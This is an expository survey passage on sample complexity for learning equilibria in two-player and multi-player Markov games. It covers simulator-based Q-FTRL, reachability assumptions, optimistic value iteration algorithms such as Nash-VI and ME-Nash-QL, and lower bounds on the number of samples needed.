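1. For each state $s$ and each of her actions $a$, it draws an action $b$ from the min-player's current policy, asks the simulator for a next state $s'$, and records $q^k(s,a)=r_h(s,a,b)+\widehat V_{h+1}(s')$.
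2. It updates a running average, $Q^k=(1-\alpha_k)Q^{k-1}+\alpha_k q^k$. The weight $\alpha_k$ starts at 1 and eventually shrinks like $(\log K)/k$, so later rounds count for more than in a plain average.
3. It computes her next policy by exponential weighting, $\pi^{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\eta_{k+1}Q^k(s,a)\big)$, where $\eta_{k+1}$ controls how strongly she reacts to differences between her actions.

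The min-player follows the same three steps with her own actions and payoffs, so one round takes $S(A+B)$ samples. Sampling every joint action once in each state would take $SAB$. Neither player needs to know which action the other chose.

In the first state of the earlier two-step game, matching coins lead to $U$, which is worth 1/2, and different coins lead to $W$, which is worth 1/3. Suppose the algorithm tries heads for the max-player and draws tails for the min-player. The game moves to $W$, so heads scores 1/3. The algorithm then tries tails for the max-player and draws tails again for the min-player, so tails scores 1/2. With $K=1000$ rounds and $H=2$, the max-player will show tails with probability about 0.58 in the second round. If the min-player also leans towards tails, tails will give the max-player more than heads does in the min-player's later samples, so the min-player will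 move back towards heads.

After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns a weighted average of each player's policies at step $h$ and moves on to step $h-1$. Exponential weighting has low regret, so over the $K$ rounds each player does nearly as well as she would have done with the best single action in hindsight. If a mediator picks one of the rounds at random and has both players use their policies from that round, the result is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the stage game. In a zero-sum game, the two average policies then form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

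Averaging policies over a whole Markov game can fail, as the two-step game showed. It works here because the values at the next step are fixed while the players learn, so each stage game stays bilinear. The simulator makes this possible by letting the algorithm collect all its data for step $h+1$ before it samples step $h$. This backward order is also why the resulting policies are Markov.

### How the variance bonus saves a factor of $H$

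Before it moves back a step, Q-FTRL adds a bonus to its estimate of each state's value. The bonus covers the uncertainty in the estimate, so that with high probability the result is at least as large as anything the player could gain by deviating. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

$$\beta_h(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{KH}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\Big(\operatorname{Var}_{\pi^k}\big(q^k(s,\cdot)\big)+H\Big),$$

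where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and the variance measures how much the sampled payoffs differ across the player's actions under her current policy.

A simpler bonus would allow for the largest possible error, about $H/\sqrt K$ at every step. Over $H$ steps that makes $H^2/\sqrt K$, so the algorithm would need $K\approx H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The variance bonus is smaller for the same reason as in the plug-in method. The total reward of an episode is at most $H$, so the variances along an episode add up to about $H^2$ at most. The second term in the brackets also adds up to $H^2$. The bonuses of all the steps together are therefore about

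$$\frac{H^2+H^2}{\sqrt{KH}}=\frac{2H^{3/2}}{\sqrt K},$$

and $K\approx H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. The variance enters the formula without a square root, which is what allows the algorithm to add it up over the steps. To justify such a bonus, Li and colleagues had to prove a new regret bound for exponential weighting that depends on the variance instead of the largest possible payoff.

There are $H$ steps with $K$ rounds each, and every round takes $S(A+B)$ samples, so the total is

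$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4S(A+B)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ samples.}$$

The exponent of $H$ is one higher than that of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted bounds because the transition rule can now differ from step to step, so the algorithm has to learn $H$ rules separately.

Li and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs on the order of $H^4S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithms. Q-FTRL's sample count depends on $A+B$ instead, which is at most twice $\max(A,B)$, so the algorithm is optimal for two players apart from logarithmic factors. With $m$ players and general rewards, Q-FTRL finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium from $H^4S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples. This number exceeds the corresponding lower bound by a factor of at most $m$.

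In the three-step coin game, replacing $AB$ with $A+B$ gains nothing, because each player has two actions and both expressions equal four. The gain appears with more actions. It does not depend on high accuracy, since the bound holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to $H$. By contrast, *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs no simulator and uses $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ samples, but this bound applies only once the number of samples exceeds $SABH^{10}$. The paper leaves open whether algorithms of that kind can reach $A+B$ without losing their other advantages. V-learning, an earlier method that also works without a simulator, achieves $A+B$ but needs $H^6$ instead of $H^4$.

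Later work has had little left to improve for two players with a simulator. The survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents how samples are chosen as a main difference between games and single-agent problems, because uniform sampling is often enough for one agent, while games often require highly adaptive sampling.

### A chain that random play does not get through

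Without a simulator, the learner sees only the states that play leads to. Suppose a game has 20 states in a row, and the max-player has two actions in each of the first 19. One moves the game to the next state, and the other ends her progress for the rest of the episode. The only rewards are in the last state. If she chooses uniformly at random, she reaches it with probability $2^{-19}$, or about 2 in a million. Visiting it 100 times would take about 52 million episodes on average, or about 54 billion if there were 30 states in the row. With a simulator, she could sample the last state directly and would need only 100 draws.

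Reachability assumptions are meant to exclude games like this one. The assumptions differ in how they do this, and some still allow games that are just as hard.

### When an opponent could block the way

*Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) studies games that never end and have no discounting, so a player's payoff is her average reward per step. The learner controls only the max-player and faces an arbitrary opponent whose actions she can observe. Her regret is the gap between the value of the game and the rewards she collects.

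The game never restarts, so one mistake can be permanent. If the opponent can trap the learner in a bad state, she may well enter it early on, before she knows to avoid it. Her regret would then grow in proportion to the length of the game. Wei, Hong and Lu rule this out with either the strong or the mild reachability assumption described earlier. Here, both assumptions limit the expected travel time between any two states to $D$ steps.

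Their algorithm, UCSG, keeps all the transition rules consistent with the data so far and plans with the most favourable one. This optimism leads the learner to explore what she doesn't know. The algorithm replans whenever it has doubled its observations of some state and joint action. The table gives the bounds up to logarithmic factors. The last column applies when the algorithm controls both players and seeks a max-player policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal against the worst opponent.

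| Who can reach every state within $D$ expected steps? | Regret after $T$ steps against any opponent | Steps to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, under every pair of stationary policies | $D^3S^5AB+DS\sqrt{ABT}$ | $D^3S^5AB+D^2S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The learner, whatever stationary policy the opponent uses | $(DS^2AB\,T^2)^{1/3}$ | $DS^2AB/\varepsilon^3$, if the opponent can also reach every state whatever the learner does |

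The rate is much worse under the milder assumption. Over a million steps, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* calls the $T^{2/3}$ rate suboptimal and attributes it to the proof, which approximates the endless game by a sequence of finite ones. Its own algorithm is simpler because it draws a game at random from those that are plausible given the data and plans for that one, instead of searching for the most favourable.

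The chain shows how much the two assumptions differ. Suppose that a wrong action, or any action in the last state, sends the max-player back to the first state. The stronger assumption fails, because a player who always takes the wrong action never reaches the end. The milder one holds with $D=19$, because the max-player can reach the end by always taking the right action. UCSG's regret bound therefore applies to a game that random play could hardly explore. Its self-play bound does not apply, because the min-player cannot reach the last state if the max-player keeps taking the wrong action. Wei, Hong and Lu left open whether it is enough that the two players can reach every state by cooperating. They thought a polynomial number of samples might still be possible in self-play, but not low regret against a hostile opponent.

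A small change makes the game much harder without violating the milder assumption. The max-player now advances only if her coin matches the min-player's, and otherwise returns to the start. She can match the coin with probability at least 1/2 against any stationary policy, so she can reach every state. But against a fair coin she needs 19 matches in a row, which takes $2^{20}-2$ steps on average, or about a million. The game also meets the extra condition for self-play. The bounds are still polynomial in $D$, but $D$ roughly doubles with each state added to the chain.

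### Players who see only their own rewards

UCSG keeps counts for every joint action, so it can be used only when the opponent's actions are visible. Daskalakis and colleagues consider players who see only the state, their own action and the reward. Each player uses the episodes she has played to estimate how small changes to her action probabilities would affect the total reward, then shifts them in the direction that helps her. The convergence proof requires one player to learn much more slowly than the other.

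How well this method works depends on which states it visits, because the effect of changing behaviour at a state is proportional to how often play reaches it. If the max-player takes the right action with probability 1/2 in each of the first 19 states of the chain, increasing that probability in one state by a small amount raises her chance of reaching the end by only $2^{-18}$ times that amount, so she would see almost no reason to change.

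Daskalakis and colleagues express the problem with a *minimax mismatch coefficient*. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability that an episode starts in state $s$, and let $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be the share of time that play spends there under policies $\mu$ and $\nu$. The coefficient $C$ is

$$C=\max_{\nu}\;\min_{\mu\text{ a best response to }\nu}\;\max_s\frac{d^{\mu,\nu}(s)}{\rho(s)},$$

or the same expression with the players' roles exchanged, if that is larger. It is finite when, for every policy of the opponent, some best response visits only states in which an episode may begin. In that case, a player facing a fixed opponent cannot get stuck at a policy that is merely better than its neighbours, because every local optimum is also a global one.

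If every episode of the chain starts in the first state, $C$ is infinite. If the starting state is uniformly random, $C$ is at most 20, because the fraction of time spent in any state is at most 1. The same reasoning gives $C\le S$ for every game with a uniformly random start. Anyone who can choose where episodes begin, as a simulator allows, can therefore satisfy the assumption easily. The assumption is weaker than requiring a bounded ratio for all pairs of policies. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game in which $C$ is finite but the ratio for all pairs is not.

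They also assume that the game stops with probability at least $\zeta>0$ at every step, and they have the players sometimes choose actions uniformly at random. The random actions keep the gradient estimates from varying too much, but they would not get the players to the end of the chain. Under these conditions, the number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $C$, $S$, $A$, $B$ and $1/\zeta$, though their main theorem doesn't give the exponents.

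The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over the episodes, so she has to pick one of her past policies at random. Getting a policy for the other player requires running the procedure again with the speeds swapped. The players must also agree in advance who will be slow, so the method needs a little coordination even though it was meant to need none.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives sample bounds for both learning from play and learning with a simulator. It analyses a gradient method for *potential games*, in which a single function tracks what every player gains by changing her policy. Players may have goals other than the sum of rewards, such as visiting many different states. With a simulator, the method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium from on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, compared with $\varepsilon^{-6}$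 in earlier work. If the players learn from the episodes they play, it needs $\varepsilon^{-5}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, using the simulator reduces the number of samples by a factor of ten, ignoring constants. The comparison doesn't cover games like the original chain, because the theory assumes that the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability.

### Making the current policies converge

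A policy picked at random from the past, or an average over many rounds, is enough for computing an equilibrium. It is less satisfactory for players who compete while they learn, because their current policies may be far from equilibrium. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, therefore seek *last-iterate convergence*, where the current policies themselves approach equilibrium.

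They use *optimistic* gradient steps. Let $g_t$ be the max-player's estimate of what each action in some state is worth at time $t$. She updates twice with the same estimate:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\Pi(\hat x_t+\eta g_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi(\hat x_{t+1}+\eta g_t),$$

where $\Pi$ replaces a vector by the nearest set of probabilities. She plays $x_{t+1}$ but continues from $\hat x_{t+1}$. The second update is a guess that her opponent will behave next time as she did this time, and it turns the circling of ordinary gradient play into a spiral towards equilibrium. The min-player does the same with the sign reversed, so both players can learn at the same speed.

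In a Markov game, if policies in later states change quickly, so do the payoffs that players in earlier states are learning from. Wei, Lee and colleagues add a *critic*, a separate estimate of each state's value that moves only a small part of the way towards each new observation, in steps that shrink over time. The stage games then change slowly enough for the optimistic steps to work.

To estimate $g_t$, the players hold their policies fixed for a block of steps, mix in a little uniform play and average what they observe. This works only if play visits every state in each block. The analysis therefore makes the strong assumption that, under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most $1/\mu$. This closely resembles the stronger assumption of Wei, Hong and Lu, and the restarting chain violates it in the same way.

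If the moves were partly random, the assumption could hold but still not be useful. Suppose a player who chooses the wrong action in the restarting chain still advances with probability 1/10. Every policy can then reach the last state, but a player who always chooses wrongly needs about $10^{19}$ steps to get there. Each block's length is proportional to this worst-case time.

Under their assumption, Wei, Lee and colleagues show that about $\xi^{-8}$ steps of play bring the combined gain from deviating down to $\xi$ on average over the updates. About $\xi^{-4}$ steps bring the squared distance between the final policies and the nearest equilibrium down to $\xi$. The smaller exponent in the second bound comes largely from squaring the distance, since reaching a distance of $d$ takes about $d^{-8}$ steps. Both bounds are much larger than the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ of the simulator methods.

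The second bound also contains a constant that depends on the game and can be very small. It measures how much a player loses per unit of distance from equilibrium. If two actions differ in value by only 0.01, a player who chooses the worse one loses only that amount but is as far from equilibrium as possible. The number of updates grows with the fourth power of the constant's inverse, which is about 400 million in this example.

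In return, if the opponent settles on a fixed policy, the method converges to a best response to it and so can exploit a weak opponent, whereas UCSG guarantees only the value of the game. The method also never uses the opponent's actions.

Some of the gap to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ is unavoidable for players who learn in this way. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that in matrix games with exact and complete feedback, the current policies converge at a geometric rate, faster than the $1/T$ rate of the averages. With bandit feedback, the averages converge faster. According to *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that if two players see only their own actions and payoffs, their current policies cannot converge faster, in a mean-square sense, than $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ rounds. An accuracy of $\varepsilon$ then takes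 at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds. The bound holds even for matrix games, which have only one state, so no assumption about reaching states can remove it. Faster rates are possible if the players also see each other's actions.

### Stopping before every state has been seen

In large games, a learner usually has to stop long before visiting every state. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, examine how stopping early affects guarantees in turn-based games. Their version of Q-learning converges if the samples cover every state and action sufficiently. The resulting values are *security levels*, meaning a player can expect at least that much against any opponent.

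If learning stops earlier, the computed value of a position may depend on replies the learner has never tried. An opponent who finds one of these replies can keep the player's payoff far below that value, as Anderson and colleagues show formally and in simulations of the strategy game Atlatl. They propose choosing samples that cover the states a given set of opponent policies can lead to. The computed values then hold against every opponent in the set, but an opponent outside it may still do better.

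## How do algorithms explore when some states are hard to reach?

A learner with neither a simulator nor a reachability assumption must reach distant states through her own play, even states like the end of the earlier chain, which random play almost never reaches. The standard solution in single-agent reinforcement learning is *optimism*. The learner overestimates the value of every action by adding a bonus that shrinks each time she tries the action, then picks the action with the highest estimate. Either this choice earns a high reward or its inflated estimate falls. Untried actions keep the highest possible estimate, so she seeks them out even when they are many steps away.

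In a zero-sum game, an estimate that is optimistic for one player is pessimistic for the other. Bai and Jin therefore keep two estimates for every entry of every stage game. Before each episode, their algorithm VI-ULCB ("value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds") computes both, working backwards from the last step:

$$\overline Q_h(s,a,b)=\min\{r_h+\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\beta_t,\;H\},\qquad \underline Q_h(s,a,b)=\max\{r_h+\widehat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\beta_t,\;0\}.$$

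Here $t$ is the number of times the players have tried $(a,b)$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1}$ is the average of the next step's upper values over the next states seen so far. The bonus $\beta_t$ is about $\sqrt{H^2S/t}$. If the players have never tried $(a,b)$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the upper estimate stays at $H$ and the lower estimate at 0.

VI-ULCB was one of the first algorithms to find approximate Nash equilibria in polynomially many episodes without a simulator or a reachability assumption. R-max, from 2002, also needed neither, but Bai and Jin point out that its guarantee uses a weaker notion of regret and does not yield equilibrium policies. In a game that restarts after $H$ steps, learning does not require that the players can reach every state, even by cooperating, because states they cannot reach together do not affect anyone's payoff.

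### Two optimists who must respond to each other

The obvious way to use the two estimates is to let each player solve her own zero-sum game. The max-player would solve the game with payoffs $\overline Q$, and the min-player the one with payoffs $\underline Q$. A small example shows why this can fail. At the last step of a game, two players show coins and the min-player pays according to the matrix on the left, with heads first and the max-player's coin in the rows. They have tried every pair except two tails. If we ignore the bonus for pairs they have already tried, their estimates are

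$$Q^\star=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In $\overline Q$, the max-player secures 1/2 by always showing heads. In $\underline Q$, any policy of the min-player holds the max-player to 1/2, so the min-player may choose always to show tails. In every episode, the max-player then shows heads and the min-player shows tails, the payment is 1/2 as both expected, and the two estimates of the value agree. The value is 1/2, but the min-player's policy is bad because an opponent who showed tails would win 1 every time. The players never discover this, because the max-player has no reason to try tails.

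To prevent this, VI-ULCB requires each player's policy to be a best response to the other's, using $\overline Q$ for the max-player and $\underline Q$ for the min-player. If the min-player always shows tails, the max-player now also shows tails, hoping for 1, and they try the missing pair. If the min-player instead shows tails at most half the time, the max-player can stay with heads, and the two policies already form an equilibrium of the true game.

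Two policies that respond to each other in this way form a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, but that game is no longer zero-sum. If both players choose tails, for example, the max-player expects to receive 1 while the min-player expects to lose 0. Solving such a general-sum game is PPAD-complete, and VI-ULCB has to do it for every state and step before every episode. Bai and Jin note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds a solution quickly in practice, but nobody has a polynomial bound on its running time. Turn-based games avoid this difficulty because only one player chooses at each step, and she can take the action with the best estimate.

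### A mediator makes the computation easy

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, removed the difficulty by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium of each stage game instead. They look for a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs of actions such that

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\overline Q(a,b)\ge\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\overline Q(a',b),\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi}\,\underline Q(a,b)\le\min_{b'}\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\underline Q(a,b').$$

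These conditions amount to $A+B$ linear inequalities in the probabilities of $\pi$, so linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. A solution always exists, because every Nash equilibrium satisfies them.

In the example, a mediator could toss a fair coin to decide whether to tell both players to show heads or both to show tails. The expected payment is then 3/4 by the upper estimates and 1/4 by the lower ones. If the max-player ignores the mediator, her opponent still shows heads half the time, so she expects only 1/2 by the upper estimates whichever side she shows. The min-player likewise cannot reduce the expected payment below 1/4 by the lower estimates. The mediator's plan is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and under it the players try two tails half the time.

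A Nash equilibrium requires independent policies, so the algorithm eventually has to drop the mediator. It does this by taking *marginals*: each player keeps her own action probabilities but draws her actions independently. In the example, both players toss fair coins. The best response to the min-player's coin earns 1/2 in the true game, which is below the upper estimate of 3/4. The best response to the max-player's coin holds the max-player to 1/4, which equals the lower estimate. The two estimates therefore bound what each player could gain by deviating from the independent policies.

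This always works if the estimates are valid, for a simple reason. A player who ignores the mediator learns nothing about her opponent's recommendation, so she faces only the opponent's marginal. If $\nu$ is the min-player's marginal, the left-hand condition gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi\,\overline Q(a,b)\ge\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}\,\overline Q(a',b),$$

and the right-hand side is at least as large as anything the max-player could really earn against $\nu$. A correlated equilibrium would also do, but it would satisfy more conditions than the argument needs.

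### Nash-VI, one episode at a time

*Optimistic Nash value iteration*, or Nash-VI, combines this subroutine with smaller bonuses. Liu and colleagues start with an upper estimate of $H$ and a lower estimate of 0 for every entry, no recorded visits, and a "best gap so far" of $H$. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It works backwards from step $H$ to step 1. For each entry that the players have tried $t>0$ times, it computes two bonuses. The first, $\beta$, allows for sampling error and shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt t$. The second, $\gamma=\frac cH\,\widehat P_h(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1})$, is a small fraction of the uncertainty about the next step, where $c$ is a constant.
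2. It sets the upper estimate of the entry to $r_h+\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\gamma+\beta$, but no higher than $H$, and the lower estimate to $r_h+\widehat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\gamma-\beta$, but no lower than 0.
3. In each state, it computes a coarse correlated equilibrium $\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$ for the two tables of estimates. The averages of the tables under $\pi_h$ become the state's new upper and lower values, $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$.
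4. When it reaches the first step, it compares $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ at the initial state with the best gap so far. If the new gap is smaller, it saves the current joint policy.
5. It plays one episode, drawing both players' actions together from $\pi_h$ at every step.
6. It adds the observed transitions to its counts and updates $\widehat P$.

After the last episode, it returns the marginals of the saved joint policy,

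$$\mu_h(a\mid s)=\sum_b\pi_h(a,b\mid s),\qquad \nu_h(b\mid s)=\sum_a\pi_h(a,b\mid s).$$

The players need shared randomness only while they are learning, and it is easy to arrange in self-play. Learning produces a single Markov policy for each player.

### Why the gap between the estimates is enough

Suppose $\overline V_{h+1}$ is at least as large as the best the max-player can get against $\nu$ from step $h+1$ onwards. If the bonuses cover the estimation error, the upper estimates at step $h$ are also large enough, and by the marginal argument so is $\overline V_h$. The same reasoning applies to the lower values, and induction leads back to the first step:

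$$V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}\le\overline V_1-\underline V_1 .$$

The left side is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. The learner does not know this sum but can compute the right side from its own data, which bounds how far its policies are from equilibrium even if it has never played against an opponent who exploits them.

The bonuses are hard to choose because the best-response value $V^{\dagger,\nu}_{h+1}$ depends on $\nu$, which the algorithm computed from the same data as $\widehat P$. VI-ULCB handles this by making the bonus large enough for every possible list of $S$ next-step values at once, which costs a factor of $\sqrt S$. Liu and colleagues split the error in two instead:

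$$(\widehat P_h-P_h)V^{\dagger,\nu}_{h+1}=(\widehat P_h-P_h)V^\star_{h+1}+(\widehat P_h-P_h)\big(V^{\dagger,\nu}_{h+1}-V^\star_{h+1}\big).$$

The equilibrium values $V^\star$ do not depend on the data, so the first term is an ordinary sampling error of about $H/\sqrt t$, which $\beta$ covers. In the second term, the difference between the two values is at most the gap between the upper and lower estimates. This term is therefore at most about $1/H$ of the average gap at the next step, which $\gamma$ covers, plus a remainder of order $H^2S/t$, which $\beta$ includes.

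The gap at the players' current state is the average gap of the entries they are about to play, and each entry's gap is at most $2\beta+2\gamma$ plus the average gap at the next state. The $\gamma$ terms enlarge the gap by a factor of about $1+1/H$ per step, and the compounded factor stays bounded over $H$ steps. The initial gap is therefore at most a constant times the expected sum of the bonuses $\beta$ the players meet during the episode. If this sum is large, the players are likely to visit entries they know little about, and learning about those entries shrinks the gap. A state they almost never reach adds little to the sum, even if its bonus is large.

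We can now count. Suppose for simplicity that the bonus is $H/\sqrt t$. An entry with $n$ visits contributes at most $H(1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n)\le 2H\sqrt n$ over the whole run. There are $HSAB$ entries and $KH$ visits in $K$ episodes, and the total is largest if the visits are spread evenly:

$$\sum_{\text{entries}}2H\sqrt n\;\le\;2H\sqrt{HSAB\cdot KH}=2H^2\sqrt{SABK}.$$

Dividing by $K$ gives the average gap. The smallest gap, which the algorithm saved, is no larger than this average and falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Nash-VI bases $\beta$ on the estimated variance of the next value, which removes another factor of $H$ for the same reason as in the plug-in method and reduces the bound to about $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

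This figure leaves out the remainder, which adds about $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$ episodes. The remainder is smaller than the main term only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/S$, so the linear rate applies only to very accurate solutions. For a game with 1,000 states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the remainder is 100 times as large as the main term, and the bound still grows with the square of the number of states.

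### Learning the values directly

Nash-VI stores an estimate of the whole transition rule, which takes memory of order $S^2ABH$. Methods that do this are *model-based*. A *model-free* method keeps only the estimated values and adjusts them after each step. In optimistic Nash Q-learning, Bai and colleagues update the upper estimate of an entry after its $t$-th visit by

$$\overline Q_h\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline Q_h+\alpha_t\big(r_h+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

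where $s'$ is the next state, and treat the lower estimate in the same way with the bonus subtracted. They then compute a coarse correlated equilibrium for the current state only.

The first weight $\alpha_1$ is 1, so the first update fully replaces the initial guess of $H$. Later, the weights favour roughly the most recent $1/H$ of the visits, because older ones relied on outdated estimates of the next step. After $t$ visits, this leaves about $t/H$ useful samples, so the error is about $H/\sqrt{t/H}=\sqrt{H^3/t}$, which the algorithm uses as its bonus. The extra factor of $H$ under the root raises the number of episodes to $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$. This number grows linearly with $S$ without a second bonus, because the algorithm uses each sample once, with a next-step value that it computed before it saw the sample.

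The estimates bound the value of the equilibrium but not the values of best responses to the current policies, a problem similar to the one in the coin example. An upper estimate at step $h$ averages next-step values from many earlier episodes, each of which reflects the policy used at the time. Bai and colleagues therefore construct a *certified policy* that reproduces this averaging. The player picks a past episode at random and uses its policy for the first step. After seeing the actions, she picks one of the earlier visits to the same state and joint action at random, using the weights from the update, and switches to that episode's policy for the next step. She repeats this until the end.

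The certified policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, but they depend on the history, and the player has to store every stage strategy she has played. In a game with ten steps, that is ten million strategies after a million episodes.

*Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of episodes to $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$. Its algorithm splits the next-step value into a fixed *reference* and the remaining difference. Every sample helps to estimate the reference's average because the reference doesn't change. Only the difference requires recent samples, and it is small, so a few are enough. In single-agent learning, the latest upper estimate is always the lowest so far and makes a good reference. In a game, it can rise even if no entry of the table has risen, because a change in the lower estimates may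 move the min-player to an action with a higher upper estimate. The algorithm therefore uses the pair of upper and lower values with the smallest gap seen so far. It still returns history-dependent certified policies.

ME-Nash-QL, the algorithm in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, does not need to store a transition table or old policies. Its memory is of order $SABH$, about the size of one table of values. It fixes the reference for a state soon after the gap there falls to 1, and it never raises a state's upper value or reduces its lower value. According to the paper's second theorem, the marginals of the joint policy with the smallest gap are an approximate Nash equilibrium, so each player gets a single Markov policy. The algorithm uses $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

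All three algorithms with this rate reach it only after a long run, and the paper on ME-Nash-QL compares the run lengths. Nash-VI needs more than $S^3ABH^4$ samples, ME-Nash-QL needs $SABH^{10}$, and the algorithm of Feng and colleagues needs $S^6A^4B^4H^{28}$. For the three-step coin game with two stakes, these thresholds are about 2,600, 470,000 and $4\times10^{17}$. ME-Nash-QL needs fewer samples than Nash-VI only if $S$ is larger than $H^3$.

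### Exploring before the rewards are known

One can also avoid the general-sum stage games by separating exploration from play. Bai and Jin do this in a second algorithm, VI-explore. For each state, it treats the two players as a single agent with $AB$ actions, rewarded only for being in that state. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a joint policy that reaches the state as often as possible, and the algorithm plays this policy to collect data. Finally, it solves the game estimated from the data by backward induction, where each stage game is zero-sum again.

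VI-Zero, from Liu and colleagues, explores all states at once. It sets every reward to zero but keeps the bonuses, so its "values" measure only how uncertain the estimates are along the way. Both players cooperate to go where this uncertainty is greatest. Up to lower-order terms, about $H^4SAB\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to prepare for $N$ reward functions, and any method that solves a known game can then find the equilibria. The policies played while exploring may be very poor, whereas Nash-VI's policies improve as it learns. The factor $AB$ is also unavoidable here, since Liu and colleagues prove that any learner who explores without rewards needs on the order of $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Zhang and colleagues had found much the same for learning with a simulator.

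### How close the bounds are to the best possible

The table gives the number of episodes for a two-player zero-sum game, without constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. OMVI-SM is the algorithm of Xie and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Episodes | Running time | Policies returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | PPAD-complete subproblem | Markov |
| VI-explore | $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial | Markov |
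| OMVI-SM | $H^4S^3A^3B^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial | Markov |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial | History-dependent |
| Nash-VI | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial | Markov |
| Q-learning of Feng and colleagues | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial | History-dependent |
| ME-Nash-QL | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial | Markov |
| *Lower bound for every algorithm* | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | | |

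The lower bound comes from games in which one player's actions have no effect. If that is the min-player, the max-player faces a single-agent problem, for which researchers had already proved a lower bound of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. Swapping the players' roles gives $H^3SB/\varepsilon^2$, and the larger of the two bounds is at least half their sum.

The single-agent bound rests on problems like this one. A player may wait for up to half the episode, then enters one of about $S$ rooms and chooses one of $A$ actions. With probability 1/2 she receives a reward at every remaining step, and otherwise she gets nothing. One combination of time, room and action, unknown to her, has a slightly higher success probability of $1/2+\varepsilon/H$, which raises her expected total reward by on the order of $\varepsilon$. Distinguishing this probability from 1/2 takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trials. Each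 episode tests only one of about $HSA$ combinations, so the player needs about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

Nash-VI therefore has the best possible dependence on $H$, $S$ and $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Its bound has a factor of $AB$ where the lower bound has $A+B$. V-learning removes the $AB$ factor, but its bound has more factors of $H$.

### When the learner controls only one player

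In all these algorithms, one procedure controls both players. Learning is harder for a player who faces an unknown opponent, and how much harder depends on her goal. Bai and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, finding a best response to a fixed but unknown opponent is computationally intractable if the opponent may choose actions based on the history of play. They build a game with two states and two actions per player in which an efficient method for finding a best response would also solve *learning parity with noise*. In that problem, a learner must identify a hidden set of bit positions from strings labelled by whether an odd number of those bits are ones, and some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the belief that this is infeasible.

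So no polynomial-time algorithm can always do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, even if the opponent uses a Markov policy in each episode but changes it between episodes. The obstacle is running time rather than the amount of data. This result rules out a natural way to compute equilibria, which is to let two such algorithms play each other and average their policies.

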